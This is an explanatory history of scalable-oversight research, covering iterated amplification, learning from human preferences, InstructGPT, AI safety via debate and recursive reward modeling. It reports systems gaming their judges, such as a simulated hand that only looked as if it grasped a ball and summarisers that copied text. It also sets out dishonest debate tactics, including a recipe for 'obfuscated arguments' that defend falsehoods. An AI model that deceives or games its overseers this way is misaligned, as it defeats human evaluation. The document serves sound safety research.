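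Yudkowsky first questioned the step from aligned parts to an aligned whole. He used the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules to produce fluent Chinese replies. Even if the whole system understands Chinese, the person inside can't use it to order the dish they want. Yudkowsky argued that, likewise, good people who each handle a fragment of a computation cannot steer it towards good ends if none of them knows what it is computing. Christiano replied that he did not assume that aligned parts make an aligned whole. In his view, misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't perform those kinds of optimisation, combine them without introducing any, and repeat.

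Christiano granted that aligned agents could still carry out unaligned optimisation together. *Universality and security amplification* describes how this might happen by accident. A group asks what the user wants, gets a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour would best serve those values. Each question is innocent, but the group has started pursuing a goal of its own instead of following the user's instructions. Christiano expected to need a better theory of which kinds of optimisation cause trouble, so his reply to Yudkowsky relied on a distinction that nobody could yet draw reliably.

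Yudkowsky also asked for a concrete account of how limited agents could produce advanced ideas. He imagined agents that live for one day, start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a neural network training method that requires calculus, unless they were blindly running a smarter program. Christiano thought the disagreement was about whether people can divide up intellectual work. He proposed settling it with experiments on simpler tasks where he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

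Another objection was that a group of agents, unlike AlphaGo, can judge its progress only by its own opinions. Christiano agreed that amplification could do no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time, but he believed that people who thought for long enough would reach good enough answers.

Yudkowsky was most interested in imitation, because it might avoid a problem he called "X-and-only-X". A developer can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but not whether it also does something harmful, such as using the computer's memory to send phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would have no such hidden behavior. However, he thought exact imitation would be harder to achieve than superhuman ability. Similarly, it is easier to build a Go program that beats a particular master than one that experts can't distinguish from him. He thought any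 AI capable of exact imitation would already be dangerous. But an imitation that only had to fool a human judge could hide anything the judge would miss.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't counting on it. He hoped that a smarter overseer with access to the agent's reasoning could detect harmful side effects, and that other methods could find the situations where an agent was likely to fail badly. Imperfect imitations would then be incompetent but not malicious. This reply depended on informed oversight, which Taylor had described as an unsolved problem two years earlier. Christiano wrote that he would largely accept that his approach was doomed if either informed oversight or reliable worst-case performance proved impossible.

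Christiano had once suggested training perhaps a million different predictors of human behaviour and discarding those that real people proved wrong. Yudkowsky estimated that this would take millions of samples, each requiring a day of human thought. Christiano thought far fewer would be enough, but had become pessimistic about the method for other reasons. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and thought even a tenfold one would almost certainly be fatal.

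Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme could produce an aligned AI only if its developers already had an aligned superintelligence. Christiano agreed that most of the difficulties were real but said that rival approaches, including MIRI's, faced many of them too. Yudkowsky still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

### The 2018 experiment

In October 2018 Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested whether the training loop would work at all. They feared that it might be unstable, because the model learns from a target that changes as the model does. They replaced the person H with a short hand-written program that could divide questions but not solve them alone. A neural network X learned to answer the questions, and another network, H′, learned to imitate H so that the researchers rarely had to call H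 itself. These processes ran in parallel:

1. H divided sample questions, X answered the subquestions, and H combined the answers. The researchers recorded each of H's decisions.
2. H′ trained on these records to predict what H would do.
3. H′ took H's place and, with help from X, answered a large number of new questions.
4. X trained to give those answers directly.

At first X answered at random and was no help. It then learned the questions that H could answer without help, which let H and X together answer slightly harder ones, and so on. The researchers used five tasks, each with instances of gradually increasing size:

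| Task | Question | How H divides it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k repeats of the same shuffle? | Find where half the repeats take it, then apply the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of one variable in a list of definitions? | Find the two variables that define it, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Union find | What label does the tree containing a given point have? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
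| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network of one-way links? | Find the first point on the route, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all strings that fit a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network directly on correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, using about twice as much computation per question. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only the calls to H in the table, plus correct answers to elementary questions such as where a single shuffle sends an item. This was the main practical result, since people might be able to supply thousands of decompositions but not millions of solutions. X could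 also learn faster ways to reach the same answers instead of copying H's procedure.

Errors also built up slightly in permutation powering. X was always a little less accurate than the combination of H′ and X that it imitated. That combination was a little less accurate on each new level of difficulty than X was on the level below, because it needed several correct answers from X. The losses stayed small, but the tasks needed only a few levels.

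Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that they had simplified a great deal. Because they wrote the decompositions themselves, the experiment provided no evidence about whether people can divide up real problems, or whether a network could learn the messier decompositions people would produce. They also chose sets of questions that already included all the necessary subquestions, and trained X by imitation, although they suspected that many important uses would require training with rewards. The tasks did not test whether distillation preserves alignment, because X could only answer correctly or incorrectly.

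Christiano and colleagues had only an argument that amplification would work on realistic tasks. A person comparing two designs for a city's transit system could ask copies of X about costs, risks and how well each design serves different groups, then weigh the answers. Waiting to see which design worked better might take ten years. The copies would not need to collaborate efficiently, because even a 10 per cent improvement over a single copy would give X something to learn from. They pointed out that human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting incentives, which copies of X would not have. But people in organisations can spend years learning a subject, so the comparison does not answer Yudkowsky's question about agents that live for a day.

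In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), Christiano and Amodei said the work was at a very early stage. To avoid complications, they had not yet used a real person in the loop, but they planned to do so later.

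## Learning from human preferences at OpenAI, 2017–2022

In June 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind published the agenda's first large experiment, which tested whether a modest number of human judgments could replace a score. Christiano and Amodei got these judgments from real people, on tasks where the people needed no help. The later amplification experiment, in 2018, used a program in place of a person.

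### Comparing pairs of clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people judge less than 1 per cent of what the agent did, and trained a reward model to fill in the rest. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The agent practised, and a standard algorithm adjusted its policy to earn more predicted reward.
2. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long. They chose the better one, called them equal or said they could not compare them.
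3. The reward model trained on all the comparisons so far, and the agent then used its updated predictions.

The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them. To get rewards out of comparisons, they assumed that the chance of someone preferring a clip depends on its total reward. If R_1 and R_2 are the totals that the model predicts for two clips, then

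P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R_1) / (exp(R_1) + exp(R_2))

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. If clip 1 scores one point more than clip 2, the probability is 2.72 / (2.72 + 1), or about 73 per cent. With a gap of three points, it is about 95 per cent. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the probability that one will beat the other.

Training makes the choices people made as probable as possible under the model. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. If clip 1 scores one point higher than clip 2, the penalty is 0.31 if the person prefers clip 1 and 1.31 if they prefer clip 2, so surprising answers change the model most. The researchers also assumed people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because some mistakes happen however obvious the right answer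 is. This lowers the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 from 73 per cent to about 71.

In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), Paul Christiano and his colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of people's comparisons between video clips, and averaged the models' predictions. They asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, choosing pairs this way worked less well than choosing them at random.

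| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games, but often short of training on the score |
| Backflips by a simulated one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Moving forward on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
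| Keeping level with other cars in the racing game Enduro | About 1,300 | Mostly succeeded, but changes of background confused the agent |

The last three tasks had no ready-made reward. OpenAI's announcement post, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a two-hour attempt to write a reward function for the backflip by hand. The robot trained with that function could flip, but less elegantly than the one trained on comparisons, which had taken less than an hour of a person's time.

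On ordinary Enduro, an agent trained on human feedback even outperformed one trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car and the score did not. On Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Each of these benchmark results with human judges came from a single training run, so small differences between games mean little.

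The timing of the feedback mattered too. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some agents in Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played the same rally over and over. The reward model had learned only part of the objective from the early clips, so people had to keep judging the agent's behaviour as it changed.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an Atari agent took about $25 of computing and $36 of human labour at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were so close, asking for fewer labels would save little. For short clips that an untrained person could judge, this largely solved the problem of expensive feedback that *Concrete Problems* had raised a year earlier.

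### The hand that appeared to grasp

In this project, a simulated robot hand learned to place itself between a ball and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp the ball. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

The judges could not distinguish hovering from grasping on a flat screen, so they rewarded both. A reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would also have rewarded both. More comparisons would only have reinforced the mistake, because every judge saw the same camera view. Giving the judges better information did help.

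OpenAI acknowledged in its post that the algorithm's performance was limited by its evaluators' sense of what looked correct. In the grasping task, the researchers could easily correct for this because they knew what a grasp was and could work out that the evaluators lacked a sense of depth. With a long proof or a large program, nobody may know what the evaluators are missing. Amplification and debate were both attempts to use AI systems to find it for them.

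Amodei told The Register in 2017 that the results were so far limited to very simple environments (*OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*). The article also mentioned language as a denser form of feedback that would let a person convey more in less time.

### From games to language

Christiano's schemes needed language because an AI assistant has to explain things to the overseer. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in 2017, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that Christiano and Alec Radford, a colleague who worked on language models, had tried unsuccessfully to train a language model on human feedback in the summer of 2017.

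In 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues) showed that the method could work for language models, at least on simple tasks. The researchers started from GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time. Contractors saw four possible continuations of a passage from a book and chose the most cheerful or the most vividly descriptive. After training on 5,000 such choices, the model produced text that people preferred to the original model's 88 per cent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 per cent for description.

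The researchers did not train the model on the reward model's score alone. For a prompt x and a response y, the reward was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

where r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model gave to it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a response ten times as likely and β is 0.1, the response loses about 0.23 points (0.1 × log 10). This keeps the model close to text that the reward model has learned to judge. Without the penalty, a model rewarded for cheerfulness wrote repetitive nonsense full of cheerful words.

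During a rewrite of the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty in this formula. The model therefore sought the worst possible ratings but continued to write fluent English. The researchers had told contractors to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered this only after training had finished. They suggested that any labeller should be able to stop a training run, as workers on a Toyota production line can.

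Summarising was harder. Ziegler and colleagues called the models trained on 60,000 comparisons "smart copiers". Those trained on comparisons alone copied whole sentences 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles, though they learned to skip greetings and other preamble. Contractors preferred these summaries to ones written by people 96 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 per cent for news.

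The contractors preferred a text's first three sentences, copied out by a trivial program, to the model's summaries, so those percentages alone don't show that the model was far better than human writers. Copying keeps summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 of the model's summaries of each kind, they found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. Copying is also quick to check for, and the researchers suspected that many contractors, who had not been told to penalize it, judged summaries that way. When choosing the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with each other about 60 per cent of the time but with the contractors only about 40 per cent, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance.

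As with the robot hand, training had produced behavior that the judges rewarded but the researchers did not want. This time the judges had all the information they needed, since they could read the whole post.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, therefore put much more work into the quality of human judgments. They collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, which left time to check them. They gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and told them how well they were doing. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time on which of two summaries was better, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73 per cent).

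OpenAI researchers used 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts to train models similar to GPT-3. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, to those of the original human writers 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. The models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, which accounted for part of their advantage. After a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter version to the human ones about 65 per cent of the time. That version also summarised news articles well without having been trained on any.

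Stiennon and colleagues said they were motivated partly by longer-term concerns about misaligned AI. A summary that makes up a fact does little harm, and a reader with the original post can easily spot the error. But Stiennon and colleagues expected more powerful systems to make mistakes that were subtler and mattered more.

### Summarising books without reading them

Books were a natural next test, because a labeller cannot check a summary of a novel without many hours of reading. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) described this as a scalable oversight problem and took its approach from amplification and recursive reward modeling. Recursive reward modeling was a DeepMind proposal to train AI assistants that help people evaluate the next, harder task.

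Their method worked as follows:

1. A simple program cuts the book into passages, and the model summarises each one. It also sees its summaries of earlier passages, to give it some context.
2. The program joins the summaries of typically 10 to 13 neighbouring passages, and the model summarises the result.
3. The process repeats until one summary covers the whole book.

Each step is meant to shorten the text by a factor of five to ten. At a factor of ten, a 100,000-word novel becomes 10,000 words of summaries, then 1,000, then 100.

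Labellers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of summaries the model had written. At every level, they judged a summary only against the text it summarised, which could itself be a set of summaries. Labellers therefore did not need to read a whole book to help train the model to summarise it. Wu and colleagues estimated that each piece of training data would have been more than 50 times as expensive if labellers had read entire books.

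To test the model, the researchers took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads and paid two labellers to read each one, write a summary and rate the other summaries from 1 to 7. None of these books had been in the model's training data. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15 per cent scored 5, and human summaries sometimes received these scores too. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people.

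Errors built up as the model combined summaries of passages into a summary of the whole book. The final summaries scored much lower than the model's work on any single step, although the labellers had checked each kind of step. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues had seen only a slight build-up of errors on puzzles with one right answer.

Dividing the task caused some errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model received only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A labeller with the same passage would have had little reason to object. Wu and colleagues worried more about themes that no single passage reveals, such as a love or resentment that grows through small details. Each detail is too minor to include in its chapter's summary, so the theme is lost before the final step. The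 finished summaries often read like lists of events.

Training on the higher levels also gave disappointing results. A model trained on only the first section of each book's tree did about as well on whole books as one trained on the entire tree. The last large model trained on entire trees was noticeably worse than the version before it. This may be because the higher levels take the model's own summaries as input. Whenever training changes the model, those inputs change too, so the model always works on text unlike the text it trained on.

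The experiment went further than the one in 2018, because real people supervised a long and subjective task with the help of the model they were training. It left two parts of amplification untested. A fixed program divided the books, so the experiment did not show whether people could divide less regular problems, which Ought was studying separately. Wu and colleagues also did not distil the process into a model that reads a book and summarises it directly. That would have required a model that could take in much more text at once, and it would have saved little computation, since most of the computation went into summarising the original passages.

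### The team and its dispersal

A small group at OpenAI did most of this work. Amodei and Christiano co-wrote the 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers. Irving co-wrote the 2019 paper, and says in *Why I joined AISI* that he led OpenAI's Reflection team, which later produced the 2020 summarisation paper under Christiano. He also hired Beth Barnes, who ran experiments on debates between people.

By 2018 Irving believed that language models combined with reinforcement learning could lead to human-level AI. He told 80,000 Hours that DeepMind's AlphaGo had encouraged this view, because it played Go better than any person by combining explicit search with learned intuition. He promised Amodei a document called "Language is enough to get to AGI" and wrote it in early 2019.

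In the same interview, Irving described a disagreement that he and Amodei had sketched on blackboards in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that if developers trained a model on many examples of good behaviour and then made it larger, the good behaviour would generalise. Irving expected something to change when systems became more capable than people, and there was no data from systems that capable. This is only Irving's account, given years later. A researcher who trusts generalisation has less need for a method of judging work beyond human ability.

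Irving then moved to DeepMind, where he led the Scalable Alignment team. Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues, including Tom Brown, who had also worked on the 2017 paper. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, where he and Christiano managed the team behind the book experiment. Christiano left in 2021 to found ARC. Within about two years, four organisations had programmes led by people who had worked on the 2017 or 2019 papers.

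### InstructGPT

OpenAI had meanwhile begun to sell access to GPT-3. That model had learned to predict the next word of web pages, which is not the same as doing what a customer asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the summarisation method to the whole range of customers' requests, such as writing stories, answering questions and suggesting ideas. They hired 40 contractors and proceeded in three steps:

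1. Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 trained to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model trained to predict their preferences.
3. The model practised on about 31,000 further prompts, with the reward model's predictions as its reward.

Contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had only 1.3 billion parameters. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. On tasks that required using only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It also produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but was no less biased.

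Training on feedback made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and removed most of it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training. Christiano had said in 2017 that developers would skimp on alignment if it made their systems much less useful. But training on feedback gave customers a more useful product from a model a hundredth the size of GPT-3, so developers had a commercial reason to adopt the method.

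InstructGPT still invented facts, gave long, hedged answers to simple questions and failed to notice when an instruction rested on a false premise. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned it mostly with the preferences of their contractors and of the researchers who instructed them. Contractors who had produced none of the training data liked its answers about as much as those who had, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of a few individuals. That test could not reveal mistakes that both groups would make when judging answers.

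Ziegler and colleagues had presented their 2019 experiments in learning from unaided human judgments as a step towards amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling, all of which give the judge help from AI. InstructGPT's contractors had no such help. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released in November 2022, in nearly the same three steps as InstructGPT, and other developers trained their assistants in similar ways. In 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* described RLHF as the central method for fine-tuning the most advanced language models.

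## Debate and recursive reward modeling, 2018–2020

In *AI safety via debate* (May 2018), OpenAI researchers Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed helping human judges by training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of them, so that each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Six months later, DeepMind researchers proposed recursive reward modeling, which instead gives the judge trained AI assistants.

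### The debate game

A debate has these steps:

1. Two agents, Alice and Bob, see a question.
2. Each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who said the most useful true things.
5. That agent wins and the other loses.

Alice and Bob can be copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did. After training, the model can answer without a debate. A reward model trained to predict the human judge's decisions can decide most of the training debates, which saves human time.

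In the paper's main example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins.

The debate over Alaska and Bali left out the beaches, the cost of the flights and Alaska's summer weather. If each debater had ten possible statements at every turn, a debate of six statements could go a million ways, and the judge sees only one. Irving and colleagues argued that one is enough if both debaters are good, because each picks the line of argument that helps them most. If Alice had a stronger objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it. Similarly, someone who barely knows Go can watch two professionals play one game and conclude that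 the winner is probably stronger, without understanding any of the moves.

For this to work, a debater who abandons an argument has to lose. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching her answer from Alaska to Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was already a good enough reply to Alaska. Judges might find this rule unnatural, since people in ordinary discussions are supposed to change their minds.

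The debate proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether the claim held in a given setting.

### What a simple judge can settle in theory

To estimate how much debate could add to a judge's abilities, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a simple program, H, that must finish in polynomial time. This means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The problems H can solve alone make up the class P.

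If an agent can give H a solution to check, H can settle any problem in the class NP. One such problem is whether a route through a road network can visit every town exactly once and return to the start. Finding a route may take exponentially long, but checking one is quick. If q is the question and x is the proposed solution, H settles whether

∃x H(q, x)

which means that there is some x that H accepts. If Bob can then reply with a statement y, H settles whether

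∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

which means that Alice has some statement x that H accepts whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. This class contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, no matter how long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

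Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 78,498 primes below a million, but suppose Alice claims 78,499. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two counts have to add up to her total, so at least one is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in two, and so on. After about 20 divisions they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done some addition and tested one number instead of a million.

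The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power. Bob can point to the wrong half only if he knows the correct counts himself. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later introduced protocols that relax this assumption, because the original could require an honest debater to simulate exponentially many steps. Irving and colleagues offered the theory only as an analogy. It suggested that human feedback need not limit what a model can learn, but the judge in the theory is a program, unaffected by the fatigue or favoritism that can affect a human judge.

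Debate grew out of an attempt to understand amplification, and in theory the two can solve the same problems. They differ mainly in that amplification relies on a person, or a model trained to imitate that person, to think of the important questions, while in debate the opponent looks for them. To choose the best of 1,000 holiday destinations by comparing pairs, an amplification tree needs about ten levels. A debate needs two statements, because after one debater names a destination, the other only has to name a better one.

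### Pixels and pets

Language models could not yet hold a serious debate in 2018, so Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that had learned to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge and could not misreport them, though the debater arguing for the wrong digit could choose misleading ones.

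| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | After debate, if the liar can change digits | After debate, if the liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

These figures come from a demanding test, because the honest debater succeeded on an image only by beating all nine possible lies. Making the liar commit to a digit at the start helped the honest debater a great deal, because otherwise the liar could wait to see which wrong digit fit the revealed pixels. Most of the successful lies involved 8s and 9s, probably because the debaters could reveal only bright pixels. An honest debater could not disprove an 8 by showing a dark patch where an 8 would have a stroke.

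The experiment used no trained debaters, so it did not test whether training produces good ones. A search program chose each pixel after trying 10,000 continuations against the judge itself. The debaters' evidence also could not be false. Leike and colleagues asked whether truth would keep its advantage where statements are hard to check, and whether people could judge debaters much better than themselves at persuasion and deception.

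OpenAI also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could say anything but could reveal only one pixel. If Alice says a spot is the cat's green eye, Bob might claim it is a blade of grass. Alice can then ask why there is no green just above or below it. Eventually they disagree about the colour of one pixel, and Alice reveals it. If Alice lies about a colour, Bob can expose her by revealing that pixel, so his silence counts as agreement. In informal games the honest player usually won, but Irving and colleagues left a proper experiment for later.

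### Whether people are good enough judges

Irving and colleagues listed many ways debate could fail. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, so a debater who opens with a popular falsehood may be hard to beat. In a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, the judge may have to rule on a step whose terms they have never seen. Training could also cycle, because once both agents are honest, they may forget how to expose lies, and then one of them can start winning by lying again.

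In "AI safety via debate" (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei acknowledged that training an AI system to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. They thought it would be worse to reward both agents whenever both seemed honest, because the agents could then agree on a lie. Debate relies on each agent having an incentive to make the other lose. They hoped that short statements would leave little room for manipulation, and that an agent would win by pointing out any attempt by its opponent.

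Most of these worries are about people, and Irving and Askell (2019) argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that researchers could study them without waiting for better AI, by having people play the debaters as well as the judge. They compared debate to an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to change their mind when someone points out the bias could end up less biased, but one who enjoys hearing their prejudices confirmed could end up more biased, because the best strategy would then be to flatter them. They suggested that there is a threshold of ability above which debate helps and below which it does harm, though they called this only an intuition. In announcing the paper on OpenAI's website, they said that OpenAI was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists.

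### Debates about physics

Before moving to OpenAI, Beth Barnes was research assistant to Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief scientist, Filan said on his podcast in 2021. In the second half of 2019 she worked with Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang on debates between people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how the team took questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but confuse most people. For example, does the water level in a glass rise, fall or stay the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts? It stays the same, but a debater who understands the physics can make a good case for the other answers.

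One debater defended the right answer honestly and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes' reading. They had first planned to collect many cheap judgments from online workers and look for a statistical improvement, but the workers rushed. The results were still unreliable with better judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The team then decided to look for a clear advantage for honesty rather than a small average gain.

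They worked by finding a trick that let the dishonest debater win, changing the rules to prevent it and trying again:

| Dishonest tactic | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Avoiding questions and steering the debate away from weak points | Each round narrows the debate to one disputed claim, and the last round decides the winner |
| Making true claims that together give a false impression | The debaters can also argue about which answer the claims support |
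| Using a vague phrase and choosing its meaning later | The opponent can cross-examine an earlier copy of the debater |
| Returning to the same question without end | A debater pays part of their score to choose the next claim |
| Overstating a probability to look more certain | The score depends on how accurate the stated probabilities turn out to be |

Cross-examination was the most important addition. In one debate, the dishonest debater argued that air escapes from a floating iceberg, that the iceberg's displacement therefore increases, and that the water therefore spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The displacement of the ice alone increases, but the water would spill only if the combined displacement of ice and air increased, which it doesn't. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one could choose the meaning that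 made that step true.

With AI debaters, the honest one could question a copy of its opponent saved when the opponent made the claim. The copy would not know which step the honest debater was disputing, so it could not choose the convenient meaning. It would have to commit to one meaning or give different answers, which the honest debater could show to the judge. People can't save copies of themselves, so the team suggested that a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

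In theory, cross-examination also extended debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check. The judge would not have to read the whole solution, because the honest debater could ask a saved copy of its opponent about any part of it.

### Obfuscated arguments

The rules still let a dishonest debater make a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, even though neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called these "obfuscated arguments" in *Debate update* and had no solution for them.

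They gave an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a number 617 digits long. A quick test proves that it has smaller prime factors without finding them, but nobody knew what they were. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has any picks a number X of a suitable size and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. It has no prime factor larger than X.

At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number. They can only guess, and the dishonest debater then splits the chosen claim in two again. If the argument splits ten times and only one of the resulting 1,024 claims is false, an honest debater who guesses at each split will reach it in one of every 1,024 debates on average. In the rest, the judge finds that the last claim is true.

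The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about an honest argument by saying that it must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge sees much the same thing in both cases: a long argument, a final step that looks fine, and an opponent who insists the argument is wrong but can't say where. Bob's success in the prime-counting game depended on knowing which half was false.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that proving a number has factors is far easier than finding them, so a flaw in the proof would be easy to spot. In physics, they could find no similar way to expose a dishonest argument. They believed that for every question they had been studying, a dishonest debater could build an argument that looked like an honest one.

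There is a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, pick some statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and make two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of the two claims, A and "if A, then F", is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because in logic an if-then claim is true whenever its "if" part is false. The debater can then defend each claim in the same way with new statements, giving four claims, then eight, with still only one false.

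In theory, debate could verify even exponentially long arguments, as long as a person could follow each step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that this required unrealistically powerful debaters. If the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can use random samples. MA is thought to be far smaller than PSPACE or NEXP. Debate might still let people check arguments too long to read, but those arguments would have to be short compared with the computation used in training, or robust enough to hold despite a few mistakes.

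They thought many important decisions could not be justified in this way. A physicist may rightly be 90 per cent sure of an answer from long experience with similar problems, yet be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the similar point that an AI system's short calculation may become impossibly long when put in a form that people can judge.

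The evidence came from one team's debates on a small set of physics questions. A reader asked in the comments whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and was told that the team had not tested this systematically. However, the recipe does not depend on physics, and the problem also affects amplification, where a person might divide a question into parts that the model can't answer. Nobody could tell the resulting tree of questions from a sound one without going through all of it. Barnes and Christiano turned to methods that would let people trust what a model had learned from data without an argument for each answer. Debate researchers also kept working on the problem, and prover-estimator debate, a later protocol supported by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), was designed to address it.

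### Recursive reward modeling

In November 2018, a year before Barnes's physics debates, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind had suggested extending reward modeling to tasks that people can't judge alone:

1. Train an agent A_1 by ordinary reward modeling, on a task that a person can judge.
2. Have a person judge the work of a new agent, A_2, with A_1's help. Train a reward model on these judgments and use it to train A_2.
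3. Use A_2 to help judge A_3, and continue in the same way.

The assistants can summarise, look up facts, solve smaller problems or help the person understand how the new agent works internally.

One of the paper's examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs nearly seven hours to read a 100,000-word novel, so comparing 1,000 pairs of novels would take about 13,300 hours. If assistants instead prepared a 2,000-word report on each novel's plot, characters, prose and spelling, the person could read each report in eight minutes and make the same comparisons in about 270 hours. (These figures are invented.) Each assistant's job is easier than the novelist's because it covers one aspect of the book and involves far less writing, and most educated people could do it.

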